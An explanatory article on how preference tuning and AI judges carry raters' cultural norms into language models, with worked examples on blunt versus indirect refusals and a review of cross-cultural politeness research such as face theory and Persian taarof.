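# Whose norms should raters apply when a language model is tuned for many cultures?

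## How does preference tuning turn raters' judgements into a model's habits?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, get most of their knowledge from predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text. How they respond to users depends largely on later training. In one stage, preference tuning, people called raters, or annotators, judge which of two answers to a request is better, and developers adjust the model until it tends to give the kind of answer raters prefer. Raters bring their own conventions to these judgements. Conventions are practices that are right in a group because the group expects them, such as a form of address. The model may serve users in a hundred countries, many of whom grew up with other conventions.

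Developers have three main remedies. Localized annotation means collecting judgements from raters who belong to the culture the answers are meant for. A universal rubric is a single set of written criteria for judging answers to all users. Per-region fine-tuning means training a separate version of the model, or a separate add-on, for each country or region.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a letter falsely stating that his cousin worked at his firm for three years. The chatbot could reply, "No. I can't write that, because it isn't true." Or it could reply, "It's kind of you to look out for your cousin. A letter about the qualities you have seen in him yourself could carry real weight, and I'd be glad to help with one." Both replies withhold the false letter, so they have the same refusal threshold, the point at which a model declines, but they differ in refusal form. Raters who understand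 both replies correctly may still disagree about them. Those who prize plain speech may find the indirect reply evasive, since the user might not notice that it is a refusal, while those from a place where an open "no" shames the person who asked may find the blunt reply rude.

### From a choice to a score

First, a model, usually an earlier version of the one being trained, writes two or more candidate responses to a user's request, called the prompt. These candidates limit what raters can express. If both open with "No", a rater who wants a less direct answer has no way to ask for it.

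*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles that instructions can give a rater. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the best-known form of preference tuning. A rater may extend the designers' own view, supply evidence about some fact, or speak with the authority of the public. For the false letter, the instructions for these three roles might ask, in order, "Which refusal would our company want to send?", "Which refusal would humiliate this user less?" and "Which do you prefer?" Only the third question openly invites raters to apply local conventions, but they will probably apply them to the second as well, because people judge what is humiliating by the standards of their own culture. The rater norm is the standard that raters end up applying, whether it is their own or the developer's.

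The rater picks one of two responses, and the developer stores the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one, usually without the rater's identity. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) describes real datasets as pools of anonymous raters with very different tastes, values and expertise.

From these records the developer trains a reward model, which predicts which answer raters would prefer. It is typically a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, the reward r, for a prompt and an answer. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, links rewards to choices:

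P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The predicted chance that a rater prefers one response to another is the logistic function of the gap between their rewards. A gap of 0 means an even chance, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts the rewards until the predicted chances fit the raters' recorded choices as well as possible. Adding the same constant to every reward does not change the predictions, because they depend only on the gap.

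Raters' individual choices grow into a model's habits because the reward model also scores answers that no rater has read. If blunt refusals keep winning, bluntness itself comes to raise the score, both for requests about forged letters and for others that look similar. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, observes that preference tuning works on whole responses and carries over to new domains far better than training a model to imitate example answers. In Lambert's example, a user panics about a presentation, and preference tuning largely determines whether the reply is brisk ("stop overthinking it") or sympathetic. Preference tuning is now only one part of the training that follows the initial training on text, and a growing share of the computing goes to reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Tact can't be checked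 this way, so it is still trained mostly through preference judgements.

### From a score to a habit

The developer now tunes the language model to earn high rewards, with a brake. The standard objective is to maximize

average reward − β × divergence from the starting model

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the tuned model's probabilities have moved from those of the model before tuning. It is zero if nothing has changed. The penalty on this divergence, weighted by the number β, is meant to keep the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and to preserve some variety in the answers.

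This problem has an exact solution. For any two answers, write "odds" for the probability of one divided by the probability of the other. Then

tuned odds = starting odds × exp(reward gap / β)

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), showed that the reward gap between two answers can be calculated from their tuned odds, as β times the logarithm of tuned odds over starting odds. Substituting this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula removes the separate reward, so developers can fit the language model directly to the recorded choices in one training step instead of two. Each update makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, with the strongest effect where the model has the pair in the wrong order. DPO aims at the same optimum as the two-step method and, as *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*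 points out, DPO and its successors still assume a single reward.

### A model in the rater's seat

An AI judge, a language model that grades or compares answers, can take a human rater's place. It receives the prompt, the candidate answers and some written criteria, and it outputs a choice. The later training steps can stay the same. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, was the first to document this on a large scale, under the name constitutional AI. Developers write a list of principles, called the constitution, and a model picks whichever of two answers better fits a principle from the list.

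Much of the appeal of AI judges is their low cost. Lambert puts a human comparison at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and a comparison by a strong AI model at less than a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data are noisy but have little bias, while AI data have little noise and more bias. That trade is awkward for conventions, because an AI judge that favors bluntness will do so in every comparison, whereas human raters with the same lean will still sometimes disagree with one another.

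Newer methods give the judge a rubric for each prompt, with hard rules and softer principles or with numerical weights. For the false letter, a rubric might have one hard rule (the answer does not supply the letter) and two principles (it states the refusal openly; it offers a truthful alternative). Both replies pass the hard rule, but the blunt one meets only the first principle and the indirect one only the second. The choice between them therefore depends on the weights, and whoever set those weights has decided the question on which the two cultures differ. If the rubric's only criterion is which answer is "more respectful", the judge applies the sense of respect it learned in training, which may go back to an earlier group of raters.

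Even when local people write the prompts used in preference tuning, an AI judge can decide which replies count as good. For *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) paid native speakers of eight languages to write harmful prompts, about 900 per language, and to mark each harm as global or local. One local example, in Filipino, is a request for reasons why the Badjao, an indigenous group, should not get an education. The researchers had a model generate more prompts from a sample of these, and two models answered them. OpenAI's GPT-4 then chose the better answer in each pair, and the researchers used DPO to train a model on those choices.

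### Two pools, one model

In this invented example, two pools of raters compare the two refusals. Pool A, whose raters favour plain speech, supplies 70% of the comparisons and picks the blunt refusal 80% of the time. Pool B supplies the other 30% and picks it 20% of the time. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that real pools also disagree substantially when they judge the same items.

A single reward model trained on the merged data learns the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by how much each group contributes, a result that Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, derive in general form. Here:

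0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62

The blunt refusal wins 62% of comparisons overall, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives a reward gap of ln(0.62/0.38) = 0.49. With β = 0.1, the usual setting in the DPO paper, and a starting model equally likely to give either reply, the tuned odds in favour of the blunt refusal are exp(0.49/0.1), or about 134 to 1. The tuned model therefore gives the blunt refusal over 99% of the time to users from both regions, even though raters from one region rejected it in four comparisons out of five.

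The tuned model's 99% bluntness is far above the raters' 62% because the penalty for moving away from an even split is small. Going from an even split to constant bluntness gains half the reward gap, about 0.24. The divergence is ln 2, or 0.69, which becomes a penalty of only 0.07 when multiplied by β, so the optimum is close to constant bluntness. With β = 0.5 the tuned model would be blunt 73% of the time, and with β = 1 it would match the raters. DPO gives the same figures, since its best fit is the point where β times the logarithm of the odds equals 0.49.

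Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, analyse this effect and call its extreme form preference collapse. With no brake, a 51 to 49 split among raters is enough to make the majority's answer the only one. They also give reasons not to take the 99% too literally. Developers can soften the effect by stopping training early, and real starting models rarely give both answers equal probability. When the researchers sampled pairs of answers from two small open models, the models usually gave one answer of the pair nearly all the probability. If the starting model is blunt 10% of the time, the same tuning raises that to 94%, but from 1% it reaches only 57%. A tuned model's behaviour therefore depends on its earlier training as well as on its raters.

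Some developers have several raters judge each item and keep only the majority's verdict, which widens the split before training begins. With three raters drawn at random from the merged pool, the blunt refusal's share rises from 62% to 68%. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared this practice with keeping every rating, using ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Models tuned on every individual rating cut toxic output by roughly 53% more than models tuned on majority verdicts. The researchers measured toxicity rather than courtesy, but the result suggests that the dissenting votes carry information.

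### Where each remedy acts

Localized annotation changes the data. Suppose the developer hires more raters from region B and leaves everything else alone:

| Pool B's share of comparisons | Blunt refusal's share of wins | Tuned model is blunt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 62% | 99% |
| 40% | 56% | 92% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 44% | 8% |
| 70% | 38% | 1% |

Every row describes one model with one habit. Adding local raters shifts the habit and, past the halfway mark, reverses it, so users in region A get the indirect refusals that their raters mostly rejected. If the pool is exactly balanced, users in both regions are equally likely to get a blunt or an indirect refusal. Xiao and colleagues propose a different brake that makes the tuned model reproduce the raters' proportions, and in their experiments it reduced the mismatch by 29% and 41%. In the example, the model would refuse bluntly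 62% of the time in both regions.

The obstacle is hidden context, which *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines as anything that influences a rater's judgement but is not an input to the reward model. In the paper's example, a college-admissions chatbot has raters who come mostly from well-off families. Most would rather not read about Pell Grants, an American aid scheme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less, and poorer students lose the information they need most. The reward model has no input for income, so it must rank all answers in one order for everybody. The paper proves that this order follows the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each answer by its average chance of beating the others.

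Region is hidden context only when the prompt doesn't reveal it. A request in Filipino is a strong clue to the user's region, so a reward model can learn to score indirect refusals higher after Filipino prompts. But English requests from Manila, Lagos and Chicago may look identical, leaving region hidden.

Local raters can still help within a pooled model, because groups rarely disagree about everything. Chakraborty and colleagues trained single reward models on two groups of raters simulated by GPT-4. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, the reward model predicted the smaller group's choices correctly 42% of the time, worse than guessing. With equal numbers, that figure rose to 70%, while accuracy for the other group fell only from 72% to 67%. Simulated raters with deliberately conflicting tastes are a poor guide to the size of the effect among real cultures. It is still believable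 that balancing the groups helps where both can have what they want, though it can't help where they rank a pair of answers in opposite orders.

To get past that limit, the reward model needs to know who is judging. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses a design of this kind, low-rank reward modelling, in which all raters share a small set of scoring functions and each rater has a personal set of weights on them. Pool A's raters would put their weight on a function that rewards openness, and pool B's on one that rewards tact. The disagreement then survives in the reward model. Someone must still decide which weights to use when tuning, and a developer who blends them into one score is back with one habit. (There are other ways to weigh the two pools than by headcount.)

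If a universal rubric tells every rater to prefer the reply that states the refusal openly, and raters in both pools comply 95% of the time, that reply wins 95% of comparisons whatever the mix of pools. The model again learns a single habit, but one that somebody chose and wrote down. A rubric could instead tell raters to follow the user's own conventions, but the raters, and later the model, would then need some sign of what those are.

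In per-region fine-tuning, the developer trains one model on pool A's comparisons for region A and another on pool B's for region B, then sends each user to the matching version. With the same β and the same indifferent start, the model for region A is almost always blunt and the model for region B almost never is. If users share the raters' tastes and come from the two regions in the same proportions as the raters, the blunt pooled model goes against the preference of 38% of users, and the pair of regional models against 20%. Those 20% are the internal minorities, people who do not share the norms of the majority in their region. Regional tuning is worse for the fifth of region B that likes a plain "no", because the pooled model suited them.

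## Whose norms does today's preference data carry?

Each of the invented pools A and B applied its own convention. Real preference data reflects more than the raters' conventions. The people who write the raters' instructions can overrule those conventions, and the models that write the candidate responses limit the choices. Sometimes an AI judge chooses instead of the raters. A developer who dislikes a model's norms needs to know where they came from, because hiring different raters won't change the instructions, the candidates or the judge.

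### Who the raters are

The preference data behind the first chatbots came from very few people. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Of the 19 who answered a survey about themselves, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, which is three or four people in each group. OpenAI's earlier raters, who compared summaries, were "more likely to be White and American", according to *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020).

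*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's "helpful and harmless" data, also from 2022, came from 115 people, but 28 of them supplied most of it. Bai, Jones and colleagues trained an early assistant on these data (*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022), so those 28 people had a large say in what "helpful" and "harmless" meant for it.

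These pools are old, but leading laboratories have published little about the pools that replaced them. The position paper *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites an analysis which found that the developers of major models virtually stopped reporting raters' backgrounds and training after 2022. Outsiders can study open datasets much better than the data used to tune the chatbots they use.

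PRISM is an open dataset that links every rating to a profile of the person who gave it. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific, a research recruitment website. They aimed for 300 each from the United Kingdom and the United States, matched to the census by age, gender and ethnicity, and found the rest through 33 smaller studies in single countries. Everyone spoke English, and the sample still leaned White, Western and educated. Participants chose their own topics, though they were encouraged to discuss values and controversies, and rated answers from up to four of 21 models on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

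The models' ranking depended on who rated them. Google's PaLM 2 fell four places when only Americans' ratings were counted, and a small Mistral model climbed seven places among participants from Africa. Some of this variation is probably noise, since ratings from random groups of 100 participants could barely separate the top ten models. Across the whole sample, outright refusals lowered an answer's score more than disclaimers such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions."

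Kirk and colleagues also simulated a small group choosing a model for everybody. They let random groups of Americans pick the model they had rated highest, then checked how other Americans had rated it. Models picked by 100 white participants did well on average across the whole population, but they served non-white participants worse than models picked by a representative group of 100. Even the most popular model came first only 45% of the time when a participant saw it beside three others. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of tuning models to individual users, still uses these data because few other datasets are detailed enough.

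*HelpSteer3-Preference*, by Wang, Zeng and colleagues at Nvidia, reports a wider reach, with raters from more than 80 countries and data in 13 natural languages. But the number of countries doesn't show how many comparisons came from each, or whose idea of a good answer the raters had in mind.

### Whose standard they apply

OpenAI's raters in 2022 came largely from the Philippines and Bangladesh as well as the United States, but much of the standard they applied came from OpenAI. Ouyang and colleagues chose contractors partly for agreeing with the researchers. Candidates flagged text that might upset people and ranked sets of answers, and the pass mark was roughly 75% agreement with the researchers' own choices. Someone with a different sense of what offends was less likely to get the job. Those hired worked from detailed written instructions and took hard cases to the researchers in a shared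 chat room.

The instructions could even reverse the raters' priorities, regardless of their upbringing. The contractors had to put helpfulness to the user first when they compared answers for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when they judged the finished models. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that they are "aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study".

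Still, a written guide settles some matters and leaves others to the rater. OpenAI's guide for the final evaluations asks for "kindness, respect and consideration" without saying what respect looks like. For borderline cases it tells raters to ask which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant who is trying to help. Take the two refusals of the false letter. Both withhold it, so the rules on truth and harm hardly separate them, and a rater falls back on her own idea of good service. Her choices would mostly carry OpenAI's norm on the refusal threshold and mostly her own on the refusal form. (For InstructGPT itself this is hypothetical, since OpenAI had not yet trained it to refuse.)

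Other projects left the standard to the raters. Bai and colleagues let their workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit", but the task still shaped what they recorded. In conversations meant to provoke bad behaviour, workers marked the more harmful of two answers, so we can learn little from their choices about which of two harmless refusals was more courteous. Kirk and colleagues did not define a good answer. Zhang and colleagues told their raters to go only by personal opinion and to ignore what the company might value.

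The effect of localized annotation depends heavily on whether a dataset's "rater norms" are the raters' own or the client's. Recruiting in a new country brings new norms into the data if raters follow their own. But if they follow a client's guide, a company can hire in eighty countries and still collect judgments that reflect one country's standard. Many projects probably fall in between, and Ouyang and colleagues call for more research on how instructions change what raters choose.

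Agreement among raters doesn't show which kind of norm a dataset reflects. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another 73% of the time. A second group from the same vendors, who weren't screened and supplied no training data, agreed 77% of the time and ranked the models in much the same way. Ouyang and colleagues take this as a sign that their model had not simply learned the first group's quirks. But if both groups worked from the same guide, the guide could have produced the agreement as easily as shared values could. Disagreement is more informative because most of it doesn't come from carelessness. Xu and colleagues cite a study of two newer datasets in which over 30% of the examples drew conflicting judgements, and fewer than a quarter of those conflicts were due to pure error.

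### Answers that nobody shows them

In the 2025 study behind Meta's Community Alignment dataset, Zhang and colleagues measured how much the candidate responses limit a rater's choice.

The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples of 3,000 each from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for a wedding toast or for help with stage fright, with four short answers to each. One was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3. The researchers chose the other three to represent the two ends and the middle of a scale of values.

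Most of the prompts used one of two scales that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running survey of moral, religious and political attitudes in about 90 countries. One scale runs from traditional values (religion, family ties, deference to authority) to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values (autonomy, tolerance, a say in decisions).

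In all five countries, people's choices spread widely over both scales and peaked near the middle. The researchers gave the same prompts to 21 leading models and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compare each answer with the middle response. The models' answers clustered, and in English almost every score fell in the secular, self-expressive corner. These English scores matched only 41% of the human ones.

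The 41% is the share of people who scored at least as high as the lowest model score on each of the two scales. It measures how many people have tastes in the models' part of the map, not how often people like the models' answers. Participants picked the default answer more often than the 25% expected from random choice: 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India.

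The main analysis excludes those choices because the default usually overlapped with the secular or self-expressive option, which skewed the set of options. When they are included, the human scores lean towards self-expression, though many people in every country remain on the survival side and the traditional–secular scale stays balanced. The mismatch is therefore real, but the 41% figure probably overstates how poorly the defaults suit users. The drop from 61% in the United States to 35% in India fits the idea that the default suits Americans best. Translation may explain part of the drop, since the answers were originally in English.

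For preference data, how similar the answers are matters more than their average position. Developers commonly generate candidate answers by running a model several times on one prompt. When Zhang and colleagues drew four answers this way, on average only 15% of the sets contained an answer expressing traditional values and 30% contained one expressing survival values. Given the prompt "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", GPT-4o began all four answers with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. Raising the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, did not reliably help because it varied the wording more than the values.

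Suppose a religious rater always prefers a reply that speaks to her faith, but only 15 of the 100 sets of four replies she sees include one. In the other 85, she can only pick the best secular reply, so a training method that imitates chosen answers will learn mostly secular ones from her. A Bradley–Terry reward model avoids that mistake, because a quality that both answers share cancels out of the difference between their rewards. But it can learn her preference for religious replies from only 15 comparisons. Adding more raters like her won't help much if they all see the same kinds of replies. PRISM's slider at least lets a rater give every answer a low score, though low scores don't show what reply she wanted instead.

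The researchers tried a simple fix, which was to ask one model for four answers at once "that represent diverse values", without naming any values. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer rose from 30% to 53%. The models could already give such answers but didn't show this range by default. For the procrastinating user, one of GPT-4o's new answers suggested giving the task just five minutes, while another defended slowing down to enjoy a conversation.

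The researchers then tested whether the menu affects what a model can learn. A GPT-4o judge played a rater with one fixed taste and always chose, say, the most traditional of four answers to a PRISM prompt. The researchers tuned models on these choices and measured how often the tuned model's answers beat the original model's by that same taste. At 50%, tuning has achieved nothing. These are the results for a small Llama model that first imitated the chosen answers and then went through DPO:

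| Taste to learn | Four separate answers from one model | PRISM's answers, from 21 models | One model asked for diverse values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

Drawing on 21 models instead of one helped a little with the traditional and survival tastes and not at all with the other two. Even the secular taste was hard to learn from ordinary candidates, because a judge has little basis for choosing among four secular answers. Other training methods showed broadly the same pattern, with a few exceptions. In one, showing the small model ten examples of survival-minded choices failed even with the varied set of candidates.

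The AI judge is a weak point, more for some findings than others. In the survey, it agreed with the researchers' labels 80–84% of the time on the traditional–secular scale and 88–91% on the other. The researchers had selected those answers because they were clearly distinct, so the judge may do worse on ordinary ones, and its errors could shift the 41%. In the tuning test, the same judge made the choices and graded the results, which is fair if the question is whether training can pick up a given taste, regardless of whose it is.

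The two scales are a bigger limitation. On these everyday prompts, they explained differences within the five countries but not between them. Zhang and colleagues suspect the prompts were not political enough. The scales come from questions about God, abortion and national pride, which have little to do with travel tips. Neither scale measures tact or directness. Candidate sets often lack a traditional answer, and by analogy they may lack an indirect refusal just as often, but the study did not count indirect refusals.

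The released dataset uses the more varied menu. It holds 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in the same five countries, and two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. It keeps each rater's choices separate, so developers can use it to train a model for each country. The raters are less representative than the survey's participants. All of them needed some English, because the instructions were in English, and 69% of the Indian raters were men. Raters over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call. The researchers also selected a subset of 2,215 raters balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but not education.

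### When a model does the judging

An AI judge's preferences reflect norms from its training and from any written constitution it applies, which may have its own cultural slant. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) provides early evidence on models tuned on AI preferences. It compares small open models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families before and after the training that turned them into chatbots. Three of the four chatbots had learned from GPT-4's preferences and one from people's.

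One test gave models transcripts of a game in which a player describes a secret word and a partner guesses it. The players spoke American, Indian or Nigerian English, and the model had to supply the guess. Before tuning, the models did about equally badly on all three, with gaps of around one percentage point. After tuning, they did better on all three, but the gap grew to as much as 17.1 points in favour of American English. In one Mistral model, accuracy rose by 29 points for American speakers, 20 for Nigerian and 15 for Indian. Most of the gap opened when the models learned to imitate example answers, before preference tuning began, so preference data account for only a small part of it.

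The same training also changed whose opinions the models' answers resembled. Ryan and colleagues used 245 survey questions that people in seven countries had answered, and measured how closely each model's distribution of answers matched each country's. Before tuning, Llama 2's answers were 0.3 points closer to Americans' than to Jordanians'; after tuning, they were 4.5 points closer. Its answers were 2.5 points closer to Nigerians' than to Americans' before tuning, but 3.5 points closer to Americans' afterward. The comparisons with Germany and Australia changed little. These shifts are small, but all the tuned models moved in the same direction. Tuning also often improved reading comprehension in other languages, even though the developers were targeting English, so a model can get better at a language while its answers move away from the opinions of that language's speakers.

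The most direct evidence of an AI judge's norms comes from Starling, a chatbot whose reward model was trained on GPT-4's comparisons. Ryan and colleagues gave that reward model 554 opinion questions about countries, such as "Which country has the best flag?", and had it score the same answer with each of 181 countries filled in. Its ranking of countries had a correlation of 0.85 with American public opinion in a 2023 Gallup poll. This American slant may have come from GPT-4, from the text used to train the reward model's underlying language model, or from both.

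Yet the chatbot tuned with this reward model did not reproduce the ranking, and its answers stayed close to those of the model it started from. Ryan and colleagues suggest that this is because questions of this kind never came up during tuning. A reward model's bias, then, seems to reach users mainly through the kinds of prompt that developers choose to train on. Those prompts may rarely ask about the best flag, but they regularly call for a polite answer, so a bias about politeness could still reach users.

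Ryan and colleagues used small models from 2023 and survey questions with fixed answers. Zhang and colleagues add newer and often much larger models, answers in the models' own words, and people's choices among real chatbot replies. They did not compare models before and after tuning, so they can't say which stage of training produced the lean, but it appears across 21 models from several companies. Their survey also suggests that "American norms" is too coarse a label, since a secular default is out of step with traditional Americans as well as with traditional Indians. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese as in English, but less strongly, while in Hindi some gave more traditional and survival-minded answers. An Indian user who switches from Hindi to English may therefore get answers that reflect different values from the same model.

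## How much do cultures differ over politeness and directness?

The value scales in Zhang and colleagues' survey cover God, family and autonomy, but not tact. Linguists have compared tact across cultures since the 1970s, mostly by studying how people talk to one another.

### Face and what threatens it

The standard theory comes from Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, whose *Politeness: Some Universals in Language Usage* (1987) draws mainly on English, Tamil and Tzeltal, a Mayan language of Mexico. They start from face, the public self-image that people want others to respect. They took the term from the sociologist Erving Goffman. Negative face is the wish to act without interference, and positive face is the wish to be liked and approved of. Truman State University's *Power & Solidarity* points out that the two wishes conflict because belonging to a group brings duties that limit one's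 freedom.

Many ordinary remarks are face-threatening acts. A request presses on the hearer's freedom, a disagreement withholds approval, and an apology costs the speaker some face. Brown and Levinson express the weight of such an act as a sum:

W = D + P + R

D is the social distance between the two people, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is how large an imposition the act counts as in their culture. The heavier the act, the more the speaker softens it. A speaker who wants to borrow a car can ask directly ("Lend me your car"), add friendliness ("Be an angel and lend me your car"), add deference ("I'm sorry to ask, but could I possibly borrow your car?"), hint ("My car's broken down and I have a flight at six") or not ask at all. The sum only expresses the claim, since distance and power have no units.

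On this theory, the values of the inputs differ between cultures. If a job title carries more weight in Osaka than in Chicago, P is larger in Osaka, and the same request to a boss needs more softening there.

Applied to a chatbot, the formula predicts that users have no need to be polite but that the machine may still need to be. A user who asks a machine for a recipe imposes on nobody, so she has nothing to soften, but a machine that calls her essay weak or declines her request may still threaten her face. The evidence fits the prediction about users well. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), which covers 250,000 conversations, classes users' tone as blunt (terse commands with no softening) in 81.5% of them and as polite in 5.6%. *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue* (Elsweiler, Elsweiler and Ziegner, 2026) analyses 30 chats in which British and American cooks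 followed a recipe with an assistant's help. Sixteen of the cooks mostly typed things like "next", and one apologised to the assistant. Earlier research it reviews suggests that users reserve softening for humans but still value politeness in a machine. How people talk to an assistant is therefore poor evidence of how they want it to talk to them.

### Politeness as knowing one's place

The best-known objection to Brown and Levinson comes from Japanese. Yoshiko Matsumoto (1988) pointed out that Japanese speakers must choose a verb form even to say "Today is Saturday": *da* to a friend, *desu* to an acquaintance, *de gozaimasu* on a very formal occasion. The remark threatens nobody's face, so there is nothing to soften, but none of the forms is neutral. Sachiko Ide (1989) called this side of politeness *wakimae*, or discernment. The speaker judges the relationship and uses the form it requires,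 so saying a plain *da* to one's company president is more a mistake than a strategy of being blunt.

Matsumoto also doubted that negative face matters everywhere. On meeting someone, Japanese people say *yoroshiku onegaishimasu*, roughly "please treat me well". The theory implies that this request should threaten the hearer's face, but it honours the hearer by admitting that the speaker depends on them. Defenders of the theory can reply that speakers also use honorifics strategically, for instance to distance themselves from a friend. Dimitrova-Galaczi, in *Issues in the Definition and Conceptualization of Politeness*, attributes the lack of an agreed definition of politeness to this tension between what is universal and what belongs to one language. Rudick and Dick McGeough (2019), in *Toward a Performative Understanding of Politeness*, review other critics who object to how much the theory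 relies on speakers' intentions.

The objection matters in practice for language models, because a model can't write good Japanese without knowing the relative status of writer and reader. Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, had OpenAI's GPT-4.5 translate five emails from American employees to a supervisor. When told only to translate, the model kept the supervisor's first name and added an honorific such as *-san*. When the prompt said that the reader was a Japanese supervisor, it switched to family names, and when given notes on Japanese etiquette, it used job titles and humbler phrasing. One email asked for a deadline extension because a dashboard was out of date. The Japanese version added "my failure to check properly", so the writer took some of the blame.

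The emails were about equally direct across prompts. In this small sample, the model adjusted the forms that mark rank much more than the strategy of the request.

### How directly people ask

Shoshana Blum-Kulka, Juliane House and Gabriele Kasper led the largest early comparison of requests, published as *Cross-Cultural Pragmatics* (1989). Their teams asked students to fill in the missing line in short written dialogues, such as one in which a student wants a flatmate to clean the kitchen. Coders sorted the requests into direct ones ("Clean up the kitchen"), conventionally indirect ones ("Could you clean up the kitchen?") and hints ("The kitchen's a bit of a mess").

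About 40% of requests in Argentinian Spanish were direct, a third in Hebrew, a fifth in Canadian French and German, and a tenth in Australian English. Despite these large differences, requests of the "could you" type were the most common in all five groups. People were also more direct when they had a clear right to ask, as when a police officer tells a driver to move a car.

In a related 1987 study, Blum-Kulka found that Hebrew and English speakers rated "could you" requests as more polite than hints, which leave the hearer to work out what the speaker wants. So indirectness is not the same as politeness, and a rater who prefers courteous answers won't necessarily prefer vague ones.

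Students filling in dialogues show what they think they would say. Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) got a little closer to real behaviour in *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* by having 86 Japanese and 89 American employees write emails to an imagined boss to ask a favour, disagree or turn down a task. The Japanese emails contained significantly more softening per 100 words, mainly apologies, polite request forms and intensifiers such as "sincerely".

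Everyone then wrote two more emails with the help of an AI draft, one direct and one indirect. On average, at least 87% of the words in the emails they sent came from the draft. The direct draft reduced softening markers in Japanese emails by 3.7 per 100 words, and the indirect draft increased them in American emails by 4.9. Drafts in the writer's own cultural style changed either group's emails by about half a marker or less. Much of this is to be expected, since people who take most of their words from a draft will change their style most when the draft is least like it, and Sakai and colleagues deliberately picked strongly contrasting drafts. It is still striking that people with a clear convention of their own will send a boss an email that departs from it because they were given an AI draft.

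Countries and languages are also crude units for comparing politeness. As Elsweiler and colleagues note, "please" is routine in British requests, whereas Americans often avoid it, especially where one person has power over the other. In emails to their lecturers, British students are deferential, while Australian students write as equals. A pool of English-speaking raters therefore contains several politeness conventions.

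### Persian taarof in 450 scenes

At the end of a taxi ride in Iran, the driver may wave the fare away and say, "Be my guest this time." This is an example of *taarof*, a Persian system of ritual politeness in which people offer, decline and insist without meaning it literally. Thanking the driver warmly and getting out would be polite by most standards, but he expects to be paid. The passenger should answer with something like "No, I couldn't possibly. Please, let me pay for your service."

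In *We Politely Insist*, Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025) built a test from such exchanges. They collected 30 kinds of taarof from academic and cultural references, wrote 150 scenes, and had GPT-4 produce two variations of each, for a total of 450. Five native speakers reviewed them. Each scene gives the model a place, two roles and an opening line. A note hidden from the model describes how the other person should respond according to etiquette. Taarof is the right response in 70% of the scenes and out of place in the rest. For example, when an employee brings everyone a traditional tea from her own culture, a chief executive who declines it seems disrespectful.

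The model played the other person and supplied the next line in English. GPT-4 then judged whether the line matched the note. Because GPT-4 was given the note, its judgements required little knowledge of taarof, and they agreed with human judgements on 94% of a sample of 50.

| Who answered | Scenes that call for taarof | Scenes where taarof is out of place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Native Persian speakers (11) | 81.8% | 90.9% |
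| Heritage speakers (11) | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians (11) | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| Five models | 34–42% | 76–93% |

The models did about as well as people with no Iranian background. Their high scores in the right-hand column don't show much knowledge of Iran, because the correct reply there is often to accept with thanks, and a model that accepted everything would do well. Native speakers scored 81.8%, departing from the written norm in almost one answer in five, so people differ even over a famous convention.

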